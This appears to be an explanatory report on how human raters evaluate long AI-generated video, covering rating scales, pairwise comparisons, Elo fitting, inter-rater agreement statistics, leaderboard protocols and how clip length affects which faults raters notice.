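# Human rating protocols for long generated video

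## What are raters asked to do, and how is their agreement measured?

Text-to-video models generate video from a written prompt. Software can score some properties of these videos, but for most questions of quality, researchers still recruit people, called raters, to watch and judge them. A rating protocol specifies what the raters see, how it plays, what questions they answer, who they are, and how the researchers combine their answers. Most leaderboard clips last 5 to 10 seconds. Long generated video, which lasts about 30 seconds or more and may contain one shot or several, is newer. Researchers mostly judge it with methods developed for shorter clips and television pictures.

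Xu, Ding and Tu (2026), in *RECAP-Forcing*, used human raters to test a method that helps video models retain what they have already generated. Their experiments use 60-second videos. Raters saw pairs of anonymised videos, made from the same prompt and shown side by side. They compared each pair on consistency, motion and overall quality, and could answer "hard to say". Nine people judged 24 pairs each, for a total of 216 judgements. The written questions and definitions in such a study form its rubric, and each separately judged aspect, such as consistency, is a rubric axis.

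The rule for combining answers can change the result even when the videos and raters stay the same. Xu and colleagues counted each "hard to say" as half a win and reported that their method won 81.3% of the consistency judgements, with 35 ties. That works out to 158 wins, 35 ties and 23 losses. Excluding the ties would raise the figure to 87%, while counting them as losses would lower it to 73%.

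### Scores and choices

In a single-video rating, the rater sees one video and scores it on a scale. The standard version comes from television. ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends a five-grade scale running from 5 (excellent) through good, fair and poor to 1 (bad). The average of the raters' scores for one video is its mean opinion score. If $N$ raters give scores with standard deviation $S$, the 95% confidence interval around that average is

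$$\pm\, 1.96\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The ITU asks for at least 15 raters. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean score is about ±0.4 points, which is wide on a five-point scale. Halving it takes 60 raters.

In *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (2026), 31 participants rated 30- and 60-second videos for overall quality, global consistency and static artifacts, and the study averaged their scores.

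Raters use the same scale differently, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Scores also vary with the range of quality in the test, which is why the ITU warns against reading them in absolute terms. A 3.8 from one study and a 3.6 from another therefore don't establish which model is better.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two videos made from the same prompt and picks the better one, so raters don't need a shared idea of what a 4 on a rating scale looks like. Pairwise comparisons are also more common than rating scales. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, surveyed 89 papers on video generation and found that nearly 70% of those with a human evaluation used comparisons, while 17 papers used three- or five-point scales.

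Comparisons have drawbacks of their own. The number of possible pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 5 models make 10 pairs per prompt and 39 models make 741. A win also shows only that raters judged one video better than the other, and both may be terrible.

Researchers also differ on whether to allow ties. In *Enhancing Train-Free Infinite-Frame Generation for Consistent Long Videos* (2026), eight annotators compared 48 pairs and could call a tie on any axis. The five expert raters in *VideoMemory* (2026) had to pick a winner even when the difference was subtle. A forced choice captures some slight preferences, but when a rater sees no difference, it records a random choice that can't be told apart from a real preference. Raters in *Echo-Infinity* (2026) instead picked the single best video from those of all the competing methods, and ITU describes a seven-step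 comparison scale from "much worse" to "much better".

### From votes to Elo scores

Zhang and colleagues point out that win rate, the obvious summary of pairwise votes, misleads when models face different opponents, because a good model compared mostly with strong ones can have a lower win rate than a mediocre model compared mostly with weak ones.

The Bradley-Terry model handles this by giving every model $i$ a hidden strength $p_i$ and assuming that

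$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i = 400\log_{10}p_i + \text{constant}.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. $R_i$ is the model's score on the Elo scale used in chess. Chess ratings traditionally change after every game, but video leaderboards now often fit all the votes together. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a single Bradley-Terry fit, reported on an Elo scale with one chosen model fixed at 1000. This reference point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

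The gaps are easy to overread. On 12 May 2026 the top three models on the public text-to-video leaderboard of Arena (2026) scored 1457, 1435 and 1372. Using the usual 400-point scale, the 22-point gap between the top two gives

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-22/400}} \approx 0.53,$$

so voters would prefer the leader in about 53 of 100 matchups. The 85 points between first and third place give about 62 in 100. For comparison, Xu and colleagues reported an overall win rate of 84.3% against the unmodified base model, which would be a gap of roughly 290 points.

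Arena put an uncertainty of ±9 on each of the top two scores, and the two intervals don't overlap. The order of those models was therefore fairly secure even though voters barely preferred one to the other, because even a small preference can be detected reliably with enough votes.

Allowing for ties matters in small studies. The plain Bradley-Terry model does not allow them, so Zhang and colleagues use an extension by Rao and Kupper that adds a tolerance parameter $\theta \geq 1$. The probability that raters prefer model $i$ to model $j$ becomes $p_i/(p_i+\theta p_j)$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the models' strengths. The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities that raters prefer either model. If two models are equally strong and $\theta = 1.5$, each wins 40% of the time and 20% of votes are ties. When $\theta = 1$, the extension reduces to the plain model.

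Artificial Analysis notes that its confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent, while votes from the same evaluator or on the same prompt can be correlated. This matters more in a study with nine raters than on a leaderboard with a large pool of evaluators. Fitting ratings to the votes also doesn't correct every imbalance in which models are paired. *GenAI Arena* (2024), an early public voting platform, found that an uneven mix of easy and hard matchups could bias its Elo rankings.

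The formula also assumes that a single strength can represent each model's quality, which holds less well for longer videos. One model might draw flickering hands but keep every character consistent, while another draws perfect hands but mistakenly changes what the characters are wearing. Which model wins then depends on what the raters happened to notice.

### Brief faults and long-range faults

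A brief fault is an error visible for a moment, such as a hand growing a sixth finger for three frames or a cup's handle disappearing and coming back. A rater can spot it just by looking at the right place at the right time. At 24 frames per second, three frames last an eighth of a second, which is about 1% of a ten-second clip and 0.2% of a one-minute video.

Raters can see a long-range fault only by comparing distant moments in a video. For example, a character might leave the room in a green coat and return in a blue one, or a claymation set might look more and more like a photograph, with no noticeable change between neighbouring frames. Any single frame might look fine, so the rater has to remember the earlier moment or go back to it.

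One reason long-range faults can occur in longer videos is that there are more opportunities for them. A five-second clip rarely has time for anyone to leave, stay away and come back. If each second counts as one moment, a five-second clip has 10 pairs of moments that could contradict each other. A sixty-second video is 12 times as long but has 1,770 such pairs, 177 times as many.

The other way comes from how many of these models work. They generate a long video block by block, using only a limited window of earlier frames, and once the opening has dropped out of the window the model has less to match. Xu and colleagues describe how small deviations then accumulate, subjects lose their identity or duplicate, and style and layout drift away from the prompt. In one of their one-minute examples, a trailing SUV dissolves into dust and duplicates.

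That SUV shows the boundary isn't always clear. A rater watching when one car becomes two sees a brief event, but one who looks away and back sees two cars and has to recall that there used to be one.

Some rubrics cover inconsistency and flickering in a single question. Zhang and colleagues define "temporal quality" by asking which video has better consistency and less flickering over time, so the answer doesn't show whether a video lost because a coat changed colour or because a texture shimmered. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) instead had raters answer separate questions on subject consistency, background consistency, colour consistency and flickering.

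### Agreement beyond chance

Even if two raters give the same answer on 82% of videos, their agreement may mean nothing, because chance alone can produce it. Suppose each rater answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" otherwise, independently of the other rater and of the video. Both answer "A" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of videos and "B" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so they agree on 82%.

Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the luck. The general form is

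$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it gives $(0.82-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0$. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values mean the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

Cohen's kappa is used for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. In Fleiss' kappa, $P_o$ is the share of rater pairs that match on each item, averaged over all items. If four raters split three to one on an item, 3 of the 6 pairs match, so the share is 0.5. $P_e$ is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share of the ratings. The correction for chance can be large. In *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of generated laboratory videos, the four raters matched on 80.7% of pairwise checks but had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, which implies that chance alone would have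 produced about 55% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

with $D_o$ the observed and $D_e$ the expected disagreement. If disagreement is simply one minus agreement, this has the same form as kappa. Alpha's advantage is flexibility. It copes with missing ratings, which is handy when each rater watches only some of a large set of long videos, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the conventional thresholds as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones.

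Both statistics are known to come out low for rare faults, even when raters agree on most videos. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of videos. If each uses the two answers equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each says "no fault" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.44. But they may say "no fault" so often because most of the videos have none. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* criticises kappa, for rating tasks in general, because it estimates chance agreement only from how often raters use each answer. It therefore doesn't account for raters correctly recognising that one answer is usually right. A low kappa on a question like "does a hand deform?" is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each answer.

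### Catching faults, agreeing, and ranking models

A better protocol can improve agreement between raters, detection of faults, and the stability of the model ranking. Detection covers how many of the real faults raters catch and how often they report faults that aren't there. The ranking is stable if new raters and new prompts would put the models in the same order. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't stand in for the other two.

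A ranking of models can be stable even when raters agree almost no more often than chance. Suppose each rater independently picks the better model's video 60% of the time, and that model appears equally often on the left and on the right. Two raters then agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.04. After 100 such votes, the better model is still ahead with a probability of about 97%.

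Zhang and colleagues found that trained laboratory raters and paid crowdworkers ranked five video models in the same order, though Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 on every axis. Part of that order was easy to agree on because one model was far ahead of the rest. *KathaTrace* (2026), a study of generated visual narratives, likewise cautions that when ratings fall in a narrow range, alpha can be near zero while overall preferences remain stable.

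The 97% depends on the raters making independent mistakes. If they share a blind spot, more votes only make the wrong order more secure.

Raters can also agree perfectly while missing the same faults. For example, two raters might watch twenty faulty videos once each. In ten the picture flickers badly, and in the other ten a coat changes colour after a forty-second absence. Both raters mark the ten flickering videos as inconsistent and pass the rest. They agree on every video, so kappa is 1, but they have missed half the faults. A rubric that covered only flicker would produce the same score.

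For *Refrain* (2026), six raters judged whether the visual style of real footage matched across a cut, and a clip got a label only if at least four agreed. Some splices of shots from different source videos were still labelled consistent. Those raters may have been right, since two unrelated films can share a look. Missing the change in the coats' colour would be a clear error, but the researchers would discover it only if they had changed the colour themselves and checked the answers against it.

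## How do leaderboards and large evaluations show video to raters today?

Two public leaderboards rank video models by pairwise comparison. Artificial Analysis uses a private pool of raters, while Arena (2026) lets anyone with an account vote. Developers also compare their own models with rivals. Meta published a set of test prompts with *Movie Gen* (2024), its report on the models of that name, and Google DeepMind used the same prompts to test *Veo 2* later that year. In all of these protocols, raters watch generated clips of no more than about 11 seconds.

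| | Artificial Analysis | Arena | *Movie Gen* | Google DeepMind (Veo 2 and 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 10 s, or the model's maximum if shorter | Typically 5–8 s | 10.7 s, against rivals at 5–10.4 s | 8 s (6 s in one test), against rivals at 5–10 s |
| Display | Both at full size in one player; the rater switches between them; up to 1080p | Side by side; resolution depends on the model | Side by side, at the rival's resolution | Head to head at 720p |
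| Playback rules | No vote until each video has played for 8 s | Voters must view both videos | Equal lengths against Sora only | Raters see the full clip |
| Who votes | Screened private raters; public votes don't count | Logged-in members of the public, on their own prompts | Three or six raters per question | Human raters |
| Checks on raters | About one matchup in five, in the text-to-video benchmarks | Login; two generations per 24 hours | Guidelines with video examples, majority votes, audits | None described |

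### Fixed settings and screened raters

Artificial Analysis generates the clips itself, so it can hold the settings constant. It requests 10 seconds of widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames per second from each model, or the nearest settings the model supports, and never upscales the video. If a model can't generate 10 seconds, raters see its longest possible clip, so the two videos in a matchup can differ in length. Raters compare clips with sound only against other clips with sound, and Artificial Analysis evens out their loudness so that no model wins by being louder.

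Each matchup comes with short, prompt-specific hints about what to look for. The prompts combine ten uses, such as advertising and animation, with ten abilities, such as rendering text or keeping a character recognisable across shots. The benchmark with sound has 1,000 prompts and the silent one has 500. Artificial Analysis retires a prompt when votes on it no longer show a difference between models, so the ranking is based more on requests that some models still handle badly. A 60% win rate on these prompts doesn't mean that a model would make the better video for 60% of ordinary requests.

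Under the eight-second rule, raters can miss up to two seconds of a full-length clip. In the text-to-video benchmarks, about one matchup in five is a quality check, a pair with a strong consensus answer. If a rater fails these checks, Artificial Analysis discards every vote from that session. It also excludes votes on the check pairs from the ratings.

Testing raters on pairs with a strong consensus answer should catch people who click at random or ignore the videos. It can't show whether raters notice faults that most people miss, because pairs that differ in those faults wouldn't have a strong consensus on the right answer.

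The current version of the text-to-video benchmarks, 2.1, uses the same prompts as version 2.0. The list of models has changed, and each model's confidence interval now includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating.

### Public votes on the voters' own prompts

On Arena, a user types a prompt or uploads an image, waits up to ten minutes, and receives two videos from anonymous models. The user has to view both before voting. When Arena announced the web version of its video voting, it argued that a broader audience would bring more kinds of prompts and more languages, making the ranking more representative of real use.

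The same arrangement makes it hard to measure how much voters agree, because only the person who wrote the prompt is asked to judge each pair.

Arena doesn't match the two videos for sound or resolution either. Some models produce sound and others don't, so a clip with dialogue can be paired with a silent one. On 8 April 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, at 720p, led the text-to-video ranking, 79 points ahead of a 1080p version of Google's Veo 3.1. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on the model, takes this as a sign that motion and coherence matter more to voters than resolution.

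The two Veo 3.1 entries just below it fit that reading. The one labelled 1080p scored 1371 ± 16, and the one without that label scored 1369 ± 14. But the raters' screens could explain the similar scores just as well, because someone watching two clips side by side on a laptop may not be able to see the extra pixels.

Arena's advantage is its size. By 6 March 2026, it had collected 246,783 votes on 37 text-to-video models. Even so, the top five models were within 15 points of each other, and the leader could have ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

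Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists many new video models between late April and 26 October, but no change in how voters see the clips. It does report that voters favoured the answer on the left in some of Arena's text, document and image-understanding comparisons. Arena now corrects for that bias when it calculates those rankings.

### Movie Gen's rule for deciding who won

Meta released its 1,003 prompts together with unselected videos from its own model, so that other developers could run the same comparison. The set was more than three times as large as those in earlier work. It covers people, animals, scenery, physics and unusual subjects, and each prompt has a label for high, medium or low motion.

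Meta's raters compared two videos at a time on several rubric axes. Three raters judged each pair on how well the videos matched the prompt and on visual quality, and the majority decided. Meta used six raters for realness and aesthetics, which it considered more subjective, although six raters can tie. It also asked raters to explain some of their choices because it had found that this improved agreement.

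Meta reduced the resolution of its own videos to match each competitor's, so that raters would not favour a video just because it was sharper. It matched length less strictly, comparing its 10.7-second clips with 10-second clips from Runway Gen3, 10.4-second clips from Kling 1.5 and 5-second clips from LumaLabs.

OpenAI's Sora wasn't open to outside testing at the time, so Meta used the 158 videos that OpenAI had published, which were probably among its best. In response, Meta generated five videos for each prompt and picked the best one by hand. This was the only comparison in which Meta described trimming the clips to equal length. It kept the middle of the longer clip, which removes the moments furthest apart and with them some of the evidence of long-range faults.

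Meta reported each result as a net win rate:

$$\text{net win rate} = \text{wins (\%)} - \text{losses (\%)}.$$

The net win rate runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the two models won equally often. To decide which differences to trust, Meta ran the same ratings four times on 381 of the prompts and calculated the standard deviation of the net win rate, $\sigma$, for each axis. A net win rate more than $2\sigma$ from zero counts as a significant win or loss. Between $1\sigma$ and $2\sigma$ the result is moderate, and below $1\sigma$ the models are on par.

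For overall quality, $\sigma$ was 5.07 percentage points. Movie Gen's net win rate against Runway Gen3 was 35.02, a clear win at almost $7\sigma$ from zero. Against Sora it was 8.23, a moderate win at $1.6\sigma$. Against Kling 1.5 it was 3.87, or $0.8\sigma$, so Meta called the two models on par.

Some axes were noisier than others. Frame consistency, which covers warped objects and objects that look different when they reappear, had a $\sigma$ of 4.08, compared with 2.52 for realness. Meta says this is because raters find it harder to decide which video is more distorted than to decide which has larger or more natural motion.

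Measuring the noise was an improvement on reporting only a win rate, but the rule is less exact than it looks because a standard deviation from four measurements is very uncertain. If the four results followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around a measured $\sigma$ of 5.07 would run from about 2.9 to 18.9.

The number of prompts matters as well. If the raters' errors are independent from one prompt to the next, the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Meta measured $\sigma$ on 381 prompts and then applied it both to the full set of 1,003 and to the 158 videos in the Sora comparison. For Sora, $\sigma$ should be larger by a factor of

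$$\sqrt{381/158} \approx 1.55.$$

With that correction, Movie Gen's lead over Sora on consistency falls from $2.0\sigma$, which is just significant, to $1.3\sigma$. On the full set, the correction instead improves Movie Gen's result, and its tie with Kling 1.5 on overall quality becomes a moderate win.

Raters judged the same videos each time, so repeating the ratings also doesn't show how much the result could change with new prompts or with new videos from the same prompts.

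*Movie Gen* also reports $\sigma$ inconsistently. The main results give 3.98 points for motion naturalness and 1.68 for motion completeness (whether a video contains enough movement), but the appendix swaps the two values. Movie Gen's net win rate over Sora on naturalness was 4.43, which is a moderate win if $\sigma$ is 3.98 and a significant one if it is 1.68.

### What developers have done since

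Google used Meta's prompts to evaluate Veo 2 in 2024 and Veo 3.1 in October 2025. For Veo 2, it showed raters every clip in full at 720p. The clips lasted 8 seconds for Veo, 10 for a model Google called VideoGen, which was apparently Meta's, and 5 for the others.

Fortune (2024) reported that 59% of raters preferred Veo 2 to OpenAI's Sora Turbo, while 27% preferred Sora Turbo, which is a net win rate of 32 points in Meta's terms. If Sora Turbo was among the "others", raters were comparing eight-second Veo clips with five-second Sora clips, even though Sora could make clips of up to 20 seconds. The extra three seconds could have helped Veo by giving raters more to enjoy, or hurt it by giving faults more time to appear.

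For Veo 3.1, Google DeepMind also ran four smaller tests of particular features, with between 80 and 364 examples each. The lengths still didn't match:

- When models worked from reference images, or from a given first and last frame, Veo's 8-second clips faced 10-second ones.
- When models extended an existing scene, Veo's 8 seconds faced 6.
- When models inserted an object into a video, Veo's 6 seconds faced 5.

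Raters watched most of these clips without sound. Google turned the sound on only when raters judged overall preference and the competing models could also produce sound.

Google introduced a newer video model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash, in May 2026. In the model card, Google postponed the evaluations until the model reached developers and business customers.

*Seedance 2.0* describes ByteDance's 2026 model, which makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds. As well as citing Arena, the paper reports scores from 1 to 5 on six axes, including motion, aesthetics and audio quality. ByteDance recruited experts from advertising and game production to judge subjective qualities, such as aesthetics, and hid the models' identities from them. It used software to measure more objective properties, such as motion stability.

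These scores contain information that a win rate would lose. ByteDance reports the share of clips that scored at least 3, which it calls usable, and the share that scored at least 4, which it calls satisfactory. On aesthetics, Seedance 1.5 and the newer Seedance 2.0 had almost the same share of usable clips, at 96.9% and 96.3%, but the share of satisfactory clips rose from 21.8% to 61.7%. The update produced many more good-looking clips without reducing the small share of poor ones.

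A company ran the tests on its own product, using a benchmark it designed, so the ranking deserves more caution than the method. Google's and Meta's comparisons have the same weakness.

### How much do research papers disclose?

Most research groups have far less money for human ratings, and their reports often give little detail. Of the 89 video-generation papers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues, 44 used only automatic measures and 45 included some human evaluation. Only nine described the interface in detail, and none shared its code. In eight papers, the researchers trained raters they had recruited themselves, and in two they used agreement between raters as a quality check.

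Many of the papers also left out how many raters took part, where they came from or what they earned. Many used fewer than 100 samples per model. Generated videos come in different sizes, and most studies either rescaled them or showed them at their original size. In roughly four in five of the human evaluations, readers can't easily tell how large the videos were or whether raters could replay them.

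The survey covers papers from 2016 to 2024, and some later ones disclose much more. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026) used 120 crowdworkers who had each completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of at least 95%, and five people judged each comparison. One assignment in ten was an attention check in which the video didn't match the prompt. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than 20% of these checks or gave conflicting answers on two or more repeated items. To avoid picking flattering videos, the researchers used the first one each model produced.

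Passing even many of these checks doesn't show that a rater watched the videos to the end, because they can often tell from a single frame that a video doesn't match its prompt.

*Motif-Video 2B* (2026) uses a simpler protocol with 40 prompts. Raters saw two clips side by side under the text of the prompt and answered two questions, one about how well each video followed the prompt and one about how coherent and plausible it looked. The report warns against ranking models whose confidence intervals overlap.

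*MSBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of videos with several shots, is closer to long video. Five annotators rated 218 videos for each of four dimensions, and every model worked from the same scripts. *MSBench* used different scripts for each dimension so that annotators wouldn't judge a video they already knew. It included questions about consistency only where they applied. Asking whether a face stayed the same makes no sense for a script without a recurring face, and only 108 of the 218 videos qualified. Pooling all the videos would have diluted the result with clips in which that fault couldn't occur. Part of the study used 15-second scripts, which are long for this field.

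### What this leaves out for long video

The best-resourced rankings of video models use clips of about ten seconds or less. They cover some long-range faults; for example, Artificial Analysis includes prompts in which something disappears from view and comes back, or in which a character appears in several shots. But in a ten-second clip the absence can last only a few seconds, so a model that changes a coat's colour after forty seconds can score as well as one that keeps it the same.

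Developers already offered longer videos when they ran these tests. Fortune reported in 2024 that users could extend Veo 2's clips to two minutes or more, but raters saw eight-second clips. Google's later test of scene extension, the feature for making longer videos, also used eight-second Veo clips. Artificial Analysis has removed nine scene-extension prompts from its video-editing benchmark because adding new footage isn't editing.

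One obstacle to rating longer videos is the raters' time. Watching two 8-second clips once each, one after the other, takes 16 seconds, or about 1,100 hours for the 246,783 votes that Arena had in March. The same number of votes on one-minute videos would take about 8,200 hours. Xu and colleagues' comparison of 60-second videos, by contrast, used 216 judgements.

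## How does clip length change what raters notice and which model wins?

Ten seconds was the usual length for test clips long before AI models made video. The ITU recommends it for television pictures, and most public collections of rated video follow that advice. Engineers use ratings of these clips to compare compression methods, which shrink a video file but cause blur, blockiness and other damage. The controlled experiments on clip length come from the same field, so their raters judged damaged real footage, not generated video.

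### Clips shorter than ten seconds

Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, tested whether raters need the full 10 seconds. They recruited 24 postgraduates at the University of Bristol and chose four sequences without cuts or sound: an aerial shot of a large house, an arrangement of bottles and cans, a revolving cage of feathers, and rippling water. They made five degraded versions of each sequence, four compressed at different strengths and one blurred, and cut each version to lengths of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds.

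In each trial, a rater watched the damaged clip and the original in random order and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the damaged clip's score from the original's and treated a bigger gap as greater accuracy, reasoning that someone who sees the damage clearly will give the damaged clip a lower score.

The gap averaged 24 points. It grew as clips lengthened from 1.5 to 7 seconds and dipped slightly at 10, but the differences were very small. Only the 1.5-second clips did significantly worse than those of 5, 7 and 10 seconds, with no significant difference among those three. When asked for the shortest clip length they felt confident judging, 12 raters chose 5 seconds, eight chose 3, and nobody chose 10.

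Mercer Moss and colleagues therefore recommended 5-second clips, which would cut a trial from 25 seconds to 15, assuming voting takes 5 seconds. Their project page, *Optimal Presentation Duration for Video Quality Assessment*, lists a second study from 2016 and extends the recommendation to single-video ratings. The first experiment found no significant difference, but it had so few raters that it could have missed a modest advantage at 10 seconds.

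The extra seconds seemed to help most when the distortion was moderate. Length made no measurable difference for the two heaviest distortions, presumably because raters could see them within 1.5 seconds, and it mattered less for the lightest compression, where there was little to find. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance. If it also holds for generated video, clip length matters most for moderately visible faults.

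Between 7 and 10 seconds, the gap for the bottles sequence rose steeply, while the gaps for the other three sequences fell. The camera was still during those last three seconds, and the picture contained static text. Mercer Moss and colleagues suspect that the stillness made the damage easier to see, particularly if raters give extra weight to the end of a clip. So even in a controlled experiment, making the clip longer also changed its content.

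### Clips longer than thirty seconds

Mercer Moss and colleagues report that in *QoE in 10 seconds* (Fröhlich, Egger and colleagues, 2012), raters scored clips of 10, 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds one at a time. Together, the clips of 60 seconds or longer had significantly higher mean opinion scores than the shorter clips, with no significant differences between lengths within either group.

Fröhlich and colleagues suggested that people watching a longer clip pay more attention to its content and become less critical of the picture. The effect was strongest in the least compressed footage, which is consistent with this explanation because faint damage should be easier to forget about. But raters who gave higher scores may have seen the damage and forgiven it rather than missed it. And if people became steadily more absorbed, the four-minute clips should have scored higher than the one-minute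 ones, but the experiment didn't detect such an increase.

If every model's scores rose equally, the ranking would stay the same, but comparing one model's mean opinion score on 10-second clips with another's on 60-second clips would be unfair. The ranking could change if absorption hid some kinds of fault better than others.

### More time to look, and more to look at

The simplest reason to expect better detection in longer clips is that raters get more chances to see a fault. Suppose a fault is visible throughout and a rater has a 20% chance of noticing it in each second. The probability of having noticed it after $t$ seconds is

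$$1-(1-0.2)^t,$$

which is 28% after 1.5 seconds, 67% after 5 and 89% after 10. This curve rises quickly and then flattens, whereas the gap in the Bristol experiment grew roughly in a straight line up to 7 seconds. Agreement should eventually improve too, because once nearly everyone has seen the fault there is less to disagree about.

Evidence from audio weakly supports this. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reports a follow-up experiment in which 30 people were somewhat better at telling real voices from AI ones in longer recordings (rank correlation 0.245). Longer recordings were also more likely to contain unscripted speech, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

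However, extra time on screen may add little to the chance that viewers notice something. In *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019), people counted how often moving shapes bounced off the edges of a display, and during the third trial an unexpected cross moved across the screen. When the cross was visible for 2.67 seconds, 38.5% of people noticed it, compared with 44.0% when it was visible for 5 seconds. If the chance of noticing it had stayed constant from moment to moment, about 60% would have noticed it in 5 seconds. Most of those who noticed the cross did so soon after it appeared.

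Wood and Simons also describe a much older experiment in which a researcher, dressed as a ghost in a sheet, walked back and forth across a cinema stage for 50 seconds during a trailer. About a third of the audience didn't report seeing the ghost. Of those who did, just over half saw it in the first five seconds.

Raters of generated video know to look for faults, so they should notice more than people counting bounces or watching a trailer. But a rater who is busy checking whether the action follows the prompt could still miss a character coming back in a different coat. Showing the new coat for another thirty seconds might not help much, since it is no longer changing.

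A longer video usually contains more brief faults, such as a hand that deforms for three frames, but it doesn't give raters more time to see each one. Suppose there is one brief fault every ten seconds and a rater has a 30% chance of catching each. The rater will find a fault in 30% of the ten-second videos and 88% of the one-minute videos, while missing 70% of the faults in both. Counting how many videos raters mark as faulty would therefore make the longer format seem far better at exposing faults than it is.

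### Where people look

Viewers should be worse at detection when they are absorbed in the content. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people watching real clips and clips generated by Google's Veo 3.1. Participants first watched 20 videos and described each in a sentence, then watched 20 more and judged whether each was AI-generated.

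In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while one stick becomes two on the apparatus that rotates it. People watching to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon as it burst and then at the remains on the table. People looking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the duplicated stick. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball gradually turns from green to brown. People who thought this clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture.

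These are two examples, and every clip lasted five seconds, so the experiment can't show whether people become more absorbed over a minute. It does suggest that instructions can counteract absorption. Across all the generated clips, people searching for signs of AI fixated more briefly and moved their eyes further between fixations, although practice could have contributed because the search always came second. Even while searching, participants correctly judged only 66.4% of the real and generated clips combined.

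Absorbed raters can still agree with each other. If everyone watches the balloon, they will all miss the second stick and agree that the video looks fine.

Differences in where raters look are a better reason to expect disagreement. Mercer Moss and colleagues argue that shorter clips should produce more consistent ratings because people look at similar places just after a scene appears, and their gazes spread out rapidly after 2 to 3 seconds. At least one of the two eye-tracking studies they cite for this used still images. In a video, a sudden movement or a cut to a new shot might draw everyone's eyes back to the same place. A one-minute video with a single shot could therefore produce more disagreement than a one-minute video with fifteen shots. The Bristol experiment doesn't test this because it used only single shots.

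A group of raters can find more faults if they look in different places. Suppose each of five raters has a 30% chance of noticing a fault. If they all look at the same things and succeed or fail together, the group finds it 30% of the time. If their chances are independent, at least one of them finds it 83% of the time. But they will agree less, and a majority vote would catch the fault only 16% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to notice it. When raters look in different places, it may be better to record every fault that anyone reports and have someone check it.

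### Why five seconds may not be enough for generated video

The kind of compression damage tested in Bristol is present throughout a clip, so cutting the clip from ten seconds to five halves the time raters have to look at the damage but doesn't remove it. Mercer Moss and colleagues deliberately chose sequences that changed little from beginning to end, and they limited their recommendation to such footage and to the rating method they used.

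Raters who see only a short excerpt of a long video can miss its errors. If a one-minute video has one brief error that could fall anywhere, a five-second excerpt has about an 8% chance of including it. When a coat is off screen for forty seconds and returns in a different colour, no five-second excerpt can show both colours. If the video's colours shift steadily over a minute, five seconds contains about a twelfth of the shift, which may be too little to see.

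The Bristol raters also had the undamaged original for comparison. A generated video has no original, so for many faults raters can only compare one moment of the video with another.

Mercer Moss and colleagues also defend short test clips by noting that the average Hollywood shot shrank from about 10 seconds in the 1930s to less than 4 in the 2000s. This argument is reasonable for tests of video compression, since raters can see compression damage within a shot. It is weaker for generated video with several shots, where a face or a room can change from one shot to the next.

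Five-second clips may still be enough for raters to judge properties that stay constant throughout a generated video, such as waxy skin, low resolution or the wrong visual style. A study could use short excerpts for those rubric axes and full videos for consistency and storytelling.

### A different winner at one minute

*One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (Dalal, Koceja and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that video length can change a ranking. The researchers trained models to make new *Tom and Jerry* cartoons. All started from the same pretrained system, which worked on three-second segments, and most had an added component to carry information between segments. In TTT-MLP, the researchers' own method, the component stores that information in a small neural network, which it updates as it processes the video. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 store it in a fixed-size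 matrix.

Dalal and colleagues tested six methods with 18-second videos, dropped two, and compared the other four with 63-second videos. For each test, a language model wrote 100 plots, and each method made one cartoon per plot. Crowdworkers saw two cartoons with the same plot, without knowing which methods had made them, and picked the better one on one randomly chosen axis. The Elo scores below are averages over four axes.

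| Method | 18 seconds | 63 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 1032 | 991 |
| Mamba 2 | 1005 | 978 |
| TTT-MLP | 1004 | 1033 |
| TTT-Linear | 1001 | Not tested |
| Sliding-window attention | 993 | 999 |
| Local attention | 962 | Not tested |

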